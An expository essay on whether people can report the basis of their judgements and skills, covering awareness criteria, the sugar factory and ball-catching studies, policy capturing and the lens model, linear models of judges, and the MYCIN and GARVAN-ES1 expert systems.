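Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), asked how much of the evidence for unconscious influences survives if researchers question people properly. They set four criteria for a measure of awareness:

- Reliability: things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the answers either.
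- Relevance: the question should concern the information that the person actually used.
- Immediacy: the question should come during the behaviour or as soon as possible after it.
- Sensitivity: the conditions should give the person the best chance of retrieving what she knows, for instance by providing the same cues that were present when she acted.

The stockings study does badly on relevance. A shopper might work along the row from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it seems no worse than the last. She would tend to end up on the right, but she would be judging quality throughout, and position would matter only because it set the order of inspection. She would be telling the truth if she said she had compared the stockings for quality and had not chosen by position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, likewise argues that sceptical readings of the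 study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about.

This is some reason to think the shopper wasn't confabulating, although it depends on a guess about how she went along the row. Her description is still a poor guide to her behaviour, because someone following the instruction "choose the best quality" couldn't predict that she would choose the right-hand pair. Her report might be faithful, as far as it goes, but incomplete and not enough for someone else to reproduce her choice.

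Not everyone accepted the stricter standard. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that poor measures limit the evidence, but thought that the review understated the evidence for unconscious influences and overlooked features of the mind's design that make people's reports likely to differ from their thinking. Immediacy is also difficult in practice, because people who expect questions during a task may start doing it more deliberately. Replying in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell rejected some commentators' starting assumption that all decision making is unconscious. The two sides therefore still disagree about who bears the burden of proof, but the four criteria are useful either way.

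### The sugar factory

The stockings study involves a single choice. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, looked at a skill that people acquire over many rounds. In their best-known task, the participant manages a simulated sugar factory. In each round she sets the size of the workforce, sees how much sugar the factory produces and tries to reach a target. The computer works out the output from the rule

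P = 2W − P₀ + r

where P is the new output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, P₀ is the previous output and r is −1, 0 or 1 at random. Both output and workforce run from 1 to 12.

Suppose that output stands at 6, the target is 9 and the random term happens to be zero each time. A sensible-looking first move is to hire 900 workers, but that gives 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, which is too much. If the manager keeps the same workforce to let things settle, the next output is 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, and the one after that is 12 again. Subtracting W from both sides of the rule shows why:

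P − W = −(P₀ − W)

With a fixed workforce, output alternates between two values equally far above and below W, unless it starts at W.

A better policy is to set the workforce halfway between the last output and the target. From 6 that means 7.5, so she hires 800 workers and gets 2 × 8 − 6 = 10. Halfway between 10 and 9 is 9.5, so she might hire 900 and get 2 × 9 − 10 = 8. Hiring 900 again gives 10. Because of the random term, the experimenters counted any output within 1,000 tons of the target as a success, so all three rounds would succeed.

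Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants significantly better at controlling the system but had no effect on how well they answered written questions about it afterwards. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk aloud as they worked. Instruction alone therefore did not transfer to performance, much as the maxims did not help Ryle's stupid chess player play better.

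Many psychologists took this as evidence for implicit learning, in which people acquire knowledge that they use but can't report. A simpler possibility is that the participants never learned a rule. They may have remembered that hiring 800 workers went well when output was at 6, and done the same the next time. Dienes and Fahey found in 1995 that people did better in situations where they had already succeeded than in new ones, as this account predicts.

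If people were storing instances, questions about how the system works in general fail the criterion of relevance. A participant could have reported everything she was using and still scored badly on them. Ericsson and Simon had made a similar point about people who sort items correctly but can't define the concept. These people may have memorised examples, in which case their account isn't missing a hidden rule.

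It is less clear that people could have reported the instances. In a later experiment, Dienes and Fahey found that participants' success in familiar situations didn't depend on recognising them as familiar. This suggests that at least some stored instances guided people's choices even though people couldn't report them.

Experimenters had also found that the people who controlled the factory best sometimes answered the questions worst, which looked like strong evidence for two separate kinds of learning. *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offered a simpler explanation. The factory has 144 possible combinations of output and workforce, with twelve levels of each. Good managers stay near the target and see only a few of these combinations, so they can answer fewer questions than bad managers, who see many more. The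 paper's two experiments supported this explanation, but only under certain conditions. Berry's involvement makes the revision more persuasive, because she had run the original study.

A more generous test is to let people explain a task however they like to someone who needs the advice. In 1989 Stanley, Mathews and colleagues had participants stop at intervals during a control task of this kind and explain to an unseen partner how to do it, then gave the explanations to beginners. The explanations eventually helped, so participants could put some of their skill into words, but their own performance improved well before their advice became useful.

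### Catching a ball

Nobody is quite sure what the participants in the sugar factory study learned. Psychologists have a much better idea of how people run to catch a ball coming straight towards them. The catchers watch the ball and adjust their speed so that their angle of gaze keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If the angle starts to fall, the ball will land in front of them, and if it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over their heads.

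Most people expect their gaze to come down when the ball does. A little geometry shows why it doesn't. Ignore air resistance, and let the ball leave at eye level and arrive at the catcher's eye after a time T. If its forward speed is u and gravity is g, then at time t it is u(T − t) away and ½gt(T − t) above eye level. Dividing height by distance gives the tangent of the angle of gaze, α:

tan α = gt / 2u

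The term T − t cancels, so the tangent rises steadily until the ball arrives. For a throw at 45 degrees, the catcher looks up at about 27 degrees when the ball is at its highest and about 37 degrees when half of its descent time has passed.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, first asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they know whether to move to catch a ball. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was a physics graduate student who was working it out on the spot and got its use wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they judged from the highest point of the ball's flight, which they can't do because nothing in the catcher's view marks when the ball reaches it.

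In the second experiment, 24 students heard an explanation of the angle of gaze and described how it would change for five kinds of throw. Their accuracy was as high as 98 per cent for some throws but only 28 per cent for a ball caught at eye level. They were equally confident about all five kinds of throw.

In the third experiment, nine people caught balls while concentrating on their gaze and then immediately picked one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. On the catches nearest to eye level, film showed that everyone's gaze had risen throughout at a decreasing rate. One person chose that description. Six chose "up and then remaining constant", which is nearly right, since the rise does slow down. The other two said that their gaze had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

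This is stronger evidence than the stocking study. The runners were asked immediately about something people can normally report, and the right answer was on the list. The main doubt is that they might have been controlling some quantity other than the angle. Reed and colleagues reply that any such quantity would have to vary so closely with the angle that a runner aware of it could easily have worked out the answer. Nine people is a small sample, but the two earlier experiments support the same conclusion.

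The results also fit poorly with Ericsson and Simon's model, which treats prompt reports of what people were attending to as the most reliable. Here the participants were trying to attend to their gaze, and some still reported what they thought must have happened. They reasoned that the ball falls and the eyes follow the ball, so the gaze must fall. This is the kind of plausible theory that Nisbett and Wilson described, and it did the catchers no harm only because they didn't use it to guide their running. Anyone who ran so as to make his gaze go up and then down would miss the ball.

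### When people's reports have been right

People have explained their choices best when they were consciously considering the cause and somebody asked them at the time. In one type of experiment, the experimenter says "good" whenever a participant uses a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun, and the participant starts to use more of them. Early researchers questioned participants briefly at the end and concluded that they had learned without noticing. When DeNike had participants write down their thoughts as they went, their behaviour changed on the trial where they first wrote down a correct hypothesis. Kennedy found that behaviour could change a little sooner, while participants were still testing the hypothesis.

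Reports are also usually right when the cause is obvious. Someone hit by a stranger, for example, will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also expected accurate reports from car mechanics and university admissions officers, who are taught what should count and are regularly corrected by colleagues. Researchers do find some agreement between the weights trained judges say they give to cues and the measured weights. But such a person may only be reciting her training, like the driver who repeats her instructor's words about changing gear.

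Errors are most likely when the real cause seems too trivial to matter or is hard to notice. People overlook the effect of the order in which they saw things, and Latané and Darley's participants insisted that the presence of other bystanders had not affected whether they helped someone in distress, though it had. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people also miss the influence of things that don't happen, such as a colleague not being friendly, and of cues like posture and tone of voice, which everyday language has few words to describe. They expected reports to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the details and fill the gaps with theory. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the third ball-catching experiment, the more skilled players were more confident in their answers before the catching began, but their answers were no more accurate.

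Someone who wants to learn from an expert can at least ask for a specific experience rather than a general theory. Ericsson and Simon cite wartime interviewers who asked pilots returning from combat to think of one occasion when they had felt acutely disoriented in the air, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

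## Comparing the weights judges report with the weights they use

Someone who says "I go mostly by the interview" is making a claim about all her decisions, so no single decision can show whether it is true. With enough decisions, a researcher can measure how much each cue, such as the interview, affects her judgement and compare the result with what she says. Psychologists call this measurement policy capturing.

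### How policy capturing works

The researcher describes many cases by the same cues, gives each cue a number and asks the judge to rate every case. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

Here Y is the rating, the Xs are the values of the k cues, the bs are the cue weights, a is a constant and e is the error, the part of the rating that the cues don't predict. The best weights minimize the sum of the squared errors. Separately, the judge says how much each cue counts, for instance by dividing 100 points among the cues.

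In an invented example, a head teacher rates four applicants for a job from their references and a trial lesson.

| References | Trial lesson | Her rating | Rating from the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Poor | 20 | 21 |
| Strong | Poor | 30 | 29 |
| Weak | Good | 62 | 61 |
| Strong | Good | 68 | 69 |

A good lesson adds 42 points if the references are weak and 38 if they are strong, so its weight is the average, 40. Strong references add 10 points if the lesson is not good and 6 if it is, so their weight is 8. The fitted policy starts from 21 and adds 40 for a good lesson and 8 for strong references.

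Suppose she says the lesson counts for 60 points out of 100 and the references for 40. She has the order right, but she thinks the references matter two-thirds as much as the lesson, although they affected her ratings only a fifth as much.

Four cases are enough here because the invented ratings are so regular. Real judges are less consistent, so researchers use dozens or hundreds of cases. They also put the cues on a common scale, because a weight per year of experience can't be compared directly with a weight per exam mark.

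### The lens model

The fitted weights describe a judge's policy but don't show whether it is a good one. If the researcher also knows how each case turned out, she can run a second regression that predicts the outcomes from the same cues. The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, sets the two regressions side by side. Its equation splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

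All the symbols are correlations:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It measures how predictable the outcomes are.
- Rₛ is the correlation between her judgements and the best linear prediction of those. It measures how closely she sticks to a fixed set of weights.
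- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and measures how well her weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is positive if she picks up something useful that the linear models miss, such as a pattern among the cues or a cue that the researcher left out.

If G is .9, Rₑ is .8, Rₛ is .7 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is .9 × .8 × .7, or .50. A computer using her fitted weights has the same G, but it applies the weights identically every time, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is .9 × .8, or .72. Replacing a judge with a model of her own judgements is called bootstrapping. It can work because people get tired, bored and distracted, which adds random error to their judgements and makes them less accurate.

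The judge loses so heavily here because C is zero. If she knew something that the linear model missed, the second half of the equation would raise her accuracy. With these figures, that half equals about .43 × C, so C would have to reach about .50 for her to tie.

### Clinicians against models of themselves

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this with judgements that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Other clinicians had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic. Meehl had picked the task because, according to clinical lore, the diagnosis depended on the pattern of scores, so adding them up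 ought to work badly.

The typical clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's .31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they modelled, though never by more than .07. A model might have an unfair advantage on the cases used to fit it, so Goldberg also fitted models to a tenth of the cases and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. The models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

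Goldberg's averages for the parts of the equation were .68 for G, .46 for Rₑ, .77 for Rₛ and .08 for C. With these values, a model gained about .07 from perfect consistency but lost about .05 by leaving out whatever the clinicians had noticed beyond the linear rule, so the net gain was small.

When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, accuracy rose to .35, and a model of the averaged ratings was slightly less accurate, at .33. This would be expected if models outperform clinicians by removing random error, because averaging had already removed most of it.

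### Random and equal weights

If a model beats the judge because it has extracted the judge's expertise, its weights should predict better than weights that don't come from an expert. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports testing this with Bernard Corrigan. For each of five tasks, they decided in advance whether each cue should count for or against, then drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table gives average correlations with the right answers.

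| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's task) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Academics' later ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

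Models of the judges predicted better than the judges every time, but equal weights predicted better than both. Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights on average, and clearly better in two of the tasks. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. Even weights from a regression on real outcomes tend to do worse than equal weights on new cases unless the researcher has about 15 or 20 cases per cue.

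Dawes illustrates the point with a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors scored features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the feature scores did predict survival. Much of the doctors' skill was in reading the biopsies, and a policy-capturing study starts after that reading is done. Likewise, a study of chick sexers could begin only after somebody had scored each bead for roundness.

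Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and models of the officers 72 per cent. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. Whether the judge or the model wins can therefore depend on how the researcher prepares the cues. (Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.)

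Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 task environments from 78 papers. The published version (2008) counts 249 environments. In the working paper, judges' accuracy averaged .55, with G at .81, Rₑ at .79, Rₛ at .80 and C at .05. Models of the judges would have averaged .64, a figure calculated from G and Rₑ rather than tested on new cases. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier meta-analyses failed to correct properly for measurement error and other design flaws, so these averages are approximate.

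The models' advantage was smaller when the judges were experts, and when judges had to find the cues themselves instead of reading them off a sheet. C averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices, which suggests that the researchers' linear models left out something valid that experts were using, and so missed part of their expertise.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people learning such tasks made better judgements when they were told how the cues relate to the outcome, but found no evidence that telling people about their own weights helped. A description of a judge's policy can therefore be useful when a computer applies it consistently, yet do little to improve the judge's own judgement.

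### What a good fit says about the judge

According to Goldberg, ten years of research had shown that a simple linear equation often predicts a judge's ratings about as well as her own repeated ratings of the same cases would. But very different weights can produce much the same judgements, so the equation's accuracy doesn't show that its weights are the judge's skill.

Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, on the same scale. One judge adds X + 2Y and another adds 2X + Y. They disagree completely about which cue matters more, but their judgements correlate .80. If the cues themselves have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the judges is

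(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

When ρ is .5, this comes to .93. With a little random error in the ratings, a researcher would struggle to tell the two judges apart. If strong references always went with good trial lessons, nobody could tell from the head teacher's ratings which of the two she had used.

A researcher can avoid this problem by making up cases in which the cues are uncorrelated, but such cases may not resemble the judge's normal work. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62 per cent of the laboratory tasks had uncorrelated cues, while none of the field studies did. Brunswik also thought that people switch from case to case between cues that carry the same information. A regression would turn this switching into one set of weights that the judge may never have used.

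The ellipses in Dawes's table show that a model can fit extremely well and still misdescribe the rule. Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. Under this rule no feature has a fixed weight, because each one's effect depends on the other two. Yet the simple sum of the three features correlated .97 with the true values. Anyone who looked only at the fit would probably conclude that the experimenters had used a sum. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called linear models of judges "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judgement without implying that the judge computes a weighted average.

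A correlation over hundreds of cases also gives little information about rare ones. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, describes what Meehl called a broken-leg cue. Someone's habits may be a good guide to where he will go this evening, but not if he has just broken his leg. A model fitted to his past movements has no weight for a broken leg, since he never had one before, but any person would see at once that it settles the question. Bolger cites studies of loan officers that offer some support for the idea that people are good at spotting such cues. An expert whose main value lay in these few cases might look almost the same as her model when the two are compared by correlation.

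Goldberg's clinicians may not have had much skill to capture. Bolger cites Howard Garb, who reviewed more than fifty comparisons and found that training made clinical psychologists more accurate but years of practice hardly did, so graduate students did as well as veterans. He suspects that clinical judgement has a low ceiling, perhaps because clinicians rarely find out whether they were right. I am therefore wary of extending Goldberg's result to skills like chick sexing, where people improve for years and learn about their mistakes.

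### What judges say about their weights

The head teacher who gave her references too many points was making a common mistake. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early comparisons of stated and fitted weights in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* and reported that judges overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how heavily they rely on a few major ones.

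This mismatch could mean that judges don't know which cues they rely on and list everything they were taught to consider. The fitted weights may also be partly wrong. If two cues are correlated, the regression may assign one of them weight that belongs to the other. When a judge says a cue is important, she may also be thinking of cases that weren't in the study. A head teacher who would never hire anyone with a conviction for violence can truthfully call a clean record essential, but if every applicant in the study has one, its fitted weight will be zero.

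Judges may also know more about their policies than they can express in points. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), people were better at recognising their own policy among other people's than at stating it. But recognition is an easier test, because someone who knows only that she cares most about price can find her policy by looking for the biggest weight on price, provided few others share her priority.

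Doctors' choices in a similar test were harder to interpret. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those the researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. If the stated policies had expressed a clear and settled view of how they prescribed, the doctors should have recognised those more easily.

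### Choosing homes and films

Recent evidence is much more favorable to self-report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two options, which were imaginary rental homes in two of the studies and real films in the other. A table described both options by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Afterwards, the participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

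Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine stated weights with their nine fitted weights. The correlation averaged .80 and .86 for the homes and .57 for the films. They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for the homes. The average prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80 or higher.

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could score a perfect 1 by naming it. But without them, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52.

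People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. For the same choices, they reported whether they had used each of three shortcuts, such as relying on one attribute or counting all the relevant ones equally. Between 35 and 47 per cent got all three right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues tested whether the participants knew anything that an outsider couldn't work out, using a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and earned a bonus for reporting that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were about .63 for the homes and .32 for the films. The participants' correlations were higher by .17 and .25, even though they had no such bonus. This was a harder test of self-report than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers had only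 a general description of the case.

The participants may still have relied on things they knew about themselves, such as having hated living in a small flat, rather than on observing how they made these choices. Morris and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films didn't give more accurate reports, and observers did no better when demographically similar to the person whose choices they saw.

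### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the reports. Suppose a judge's fitted weights for three cues are 70, 20 and 10, but she states them as 50, 30 and 20. She has understated her main cue by 20 points and doubled the smallest, which is the error Slovic and Lichtenstein describe, yet the two sets of weights correlate at .98. A high correlation shows that people know which attributes mattered more to them, but they may still overstate the importance of the minor ones. Morris and colleagues also measured the gap between stated and fitted weights, which averaged .13 and .12 for the homes and .21 for the films on a scale from −1 to 1.

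Morris and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch in earlier studies to the statistics. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone added up weighted attributes, but that model was the best fit for only 40 per cent of Morris and colleagues' participants. A weighted-sum regression with nine free weights will usually give small weights, by chance, to attributes that a person ignored, so she appears to be wrong when she truthfully says she ignored them. But this would make judges seem to understate minor attributes, so it can't explain why earlier judges seemed to overstate them.

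I suspect that the task matters more. People choosing a home from a table are consulting their own tastes and can settle on a rule, such as always taking the bigger kitchen, which they may later remember adopting. Morris and colleagues had also told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to report it. Goldberg's clinicians were trying to predict a diagnosis, using habits built up over years of training and practice, and may never have chosen their weights. The results for films fit this explanation, since only 15 per cent of people relied on one attribute and the reports were less accurate.

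Morris and colleagues accept that repeated choices with so many attributes may have pushed people towards simple strategies that are easy to report, and that attributes may be harder to notice when they aren't laid out in a table. They propose changing how people weigh the attributes in a way nobody would expect, for instance with a subtle visual cue, and then testing whether people can report the change. Researchers can go further with language models by training them to give the attributes particular weights, then asking them what those weights are.

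## Writing expert knowledge as rules: MYCIN and GARVAN-ES1

Policy capturing works out a judge's rule from her decisions. In the 1970s computer scientists tried asking experts directly for their rules and giving those rules to a computer. The resulting programs were called expert systems. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes one as a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules joined to an inference engine, which applies the rules to a new case. A knowledge engineer usually interviewed the expert, wrote down rules, ran the program on some cases and went back to ask about its mistakes. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits the term "knowledge engineering" to Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University.

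### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for infections of the blood and later for meningitis. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work with incomplete and uncertain information. In plain English, one of its several hundred rules was:

*If the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

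Gram-negative bacteria don't hold the colour of a standard laboratory stain. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The experts chose it to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

The inference engine worked backwards from a question, a method programmers call backward chaining. To identify the organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and tried them one at a time. For the *Bacteroides* rule it needed the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement, so it asked the doctor for them. If she didn't know whether the organism needed oxygen, the engine looked for other rules that could determine this. Those rules had conditions of their own, so the search continued until it reached facts the doctor could supply or ran out of rules.

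Suppose the doctor is certain of the stain (1.0) and fairly sure of the shape (0.8), and another rule has concluded with a certainty of 0.7 that the organism grows without oxygen. MYCIN took the lowest of these three numbers and multiplied it by the rule's own certainty factor, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If a second rule, perhaps about the site of the infection, supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.5, the two combine as follows:

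0.42 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71

The second rule covers half the remaining distance between 0.42 and certainty. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same answer. But the formula treats the two rules as separate pieces of evidence, so the total is too high if both depend on the same fact.

MYCIN then looked for drugs that would work against all the likely organisms. In a consultation printed in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, there were four such organisms, and MYCIN recommended gentamicin, which covers them all. It calculated the dose at 1.7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which came to 119 milligrams every eight hours.

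Judges often state their own weights badly, but the exact certainty factors that experts gave for MYCIN's rules turned out not to matter much. When the developers rounded them to a far coarser scale, MYCIN recommended mostly the same treatments for ten test cases. Dawes had found something similar when he gave every cue an equal weight.

### A blind comparison with physicians

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the specialists who judged its advice knew where it came from and disagreed with one another about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blind comparison, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed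 treatment from written summaries of the cases. They had no time limit and could use any textbooks. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as the tenth prescription for that case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and didn't know that one prescriber was a computer program.

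| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) where most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, but the best Stanford specialist got 50. With only ten cases, that margin means little, and it is safer to conclude that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists and much better than the student. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get favourable ratings from a majority of evaluators, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of them wanted two drugs.

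The scores also show how much specialists disagree. The evaluators accepted barely more than half of the Stanford specialists' prescriptions, so if a program had perfectly reproduced one expert's decisions, another expert would often have rejected them.

The trial tested more than what experts can put into words. Yu and colleagues explain that the rules drew on published case reports and hundreds of hospital records as well as specialists' experience. Doctors had also already examined the patients. One summary mentioned purpura, a purple rash that was an important clue to the diagnosis, but MYCIN could use it only because someone had noticed the rash and written it down. Einhorn's models of the biopsy ratings could also use only what people had observed and recorded.

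### Why good scores were not enough

Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost, how it would affect patients and what legal issues it would raise. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, shows a doctor typing an answer to each question. A full consultation could take half an hour. The program ran on a large shared research computer with no connection to hospital records. It also covered only a few kinds of infection, and a doctor with a feverish patient may not know at first whether the illness is one of them. Nobody had settled who would be liable for bad advice. Better rules would have widened the program's coverage but not removed the other obstacles.

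William Clancey, who also worked on the evaluation, built a tutoring program around MYCIN's knowledge base and found that the rules lacked much of what students needed. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight but left out the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. Without that reason, a student can only memorise the rule and can't tell when a child is so ill that the drug is worth giving despite the staining. Another rule checked that the patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism, only so that the program wouldn't ask whether a baby drank. MYCIN could prescribe well without these explanations, so its success at prescribing had not revealed that the rules were inadequate for teaching.

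### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum argued in the late 1970s that the main obstacle to building expert systems was getting the knowledge out of the experts. Programmers could reuse an inference engine, but each new field needed its own rules. Richards (2009) writes in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that this "bottleneck" was usually attributed to experts being unavailable, or being unwilling or unable to articulate everything relevant they knew.

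Experts' lack of time is easier to fix than their inability to explain what they know. In a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, Feigenbaum wrote that when an engineer shows an expert one of the expert's own rules, the expert agrees that it is true but adds that anyone who sees enough cases will find that it isn't. The expert then starts listing exceptions, and the knowledge base risks becoming a collection of thousands of special cases.

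Engineers could at least waste less of the expert's time. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who later wrote the history of elicitation with Lintern, compared methods he had used with interpreters of aerial photographs and planners of military airlifts. He first compiled a database from documents, then counted how many new propositions each method added for the total time it took, including preparation and analysis. Counting that extra time changes the ranking. Suppose an hour of free conversation yields 100 new facts but takes nine hours to transcribe and sort, while an hour on a set task yields 40 facts and takes one hour to analyse. The task then produces 20 facts per hour of work, twice as many as the conversation.

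In Hoffman's comparison, unstructured interviews yielded the least for the effort. Structured interviews, in which the expert went through the draft database and corrected it, did better, as did special tasks, such as making the expert work with less information or time than usual. Hoffman also recommended collecting tough cases, because an expert who has to slow down may notice steps she usually skips. Interviews about past incidents, which researchers have used with nurses and surgeons, rely on this too. But yield only measures how fast a list grows, not how much is still missing from it or whether the expert uses what is on it.

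### Whether experts have rules to give

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, thought that better interviews wouldn't help. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed his instructor gave him. With experience he also listens to the engine, and later he chooses a plan and works out what matters to it. An expert recognises that a situation resembles many he has met before and does what worked then. On this view, an expert who has to state rules goes back to the ones he learned as a beginner, so a system built from them should perform competently but not expertly.

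In Anderson's account of knowledge compilation, an expert's rules become automatic but are still there. The Dreyfuses held instead that experts have stopped using rules, so an interviewer has none to extract. To support this, they had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that he wasn't consciously reasoning from rules, but it doesn't show that he had none, because compiled rules would also work without conscious attention.

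Builders of expert systems could reply that none of this matters, because a program only needs to match the expert's output, as paramorphic models of judges often do. MYCIN's scores are also evidence that rule-based programs can do as well as specialists.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because an expert system gets many of its rules from what the expert says. If she leaves out the cues she uses to decide difficult cases, the program will get those cases wrong. The Dreyfuses pointed to INTERNIST-I, a program that covered much of internal medicine. In a test on published cases with 43 correct diagnoses in total, it found 25, the hospital's clinicians found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases at the hospital's conferences found 35. MYCIN's narrower field may have made it easier to find rules for most of what mattered.

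### Maintaining GARVAN-ES1

GARVAN-ES1, built at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, interpreted blood tests of the thyroid gland. The thyroid produces two main hormones, T3 and T4. Another hormone, TSH, stimulates it to produce more, so a high TSH often means that the thyroid is failing. The program added a comment to the laboratory's report to help family doctors, who may not know how to interpret an unusual combination of results. It worked from the test results and a few notes on the patient, so no doctor had to answer questions at a terminal. Richards notes that a 1986 review listed GARVAN-ES1 among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use.

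GARVAN-ES1 went into service in 1984, and experts at the institute kept checking its comments and asking for changes. Its developers reported that the experts accepted about 96 per cent of its interpretations at the start and 99.7 per cent four years later. Getting those last few per cent right had roughly doubled the size of the knowledge base. Chick sexers, too, had taken longest to learn the rare types.

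According to Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, by the early 1990s the program had some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It had also become difficult to maintain. A change that corrected one patient's report could alter the conclusions for others, so the engineer had to check how each new rule interacted with the old ones.

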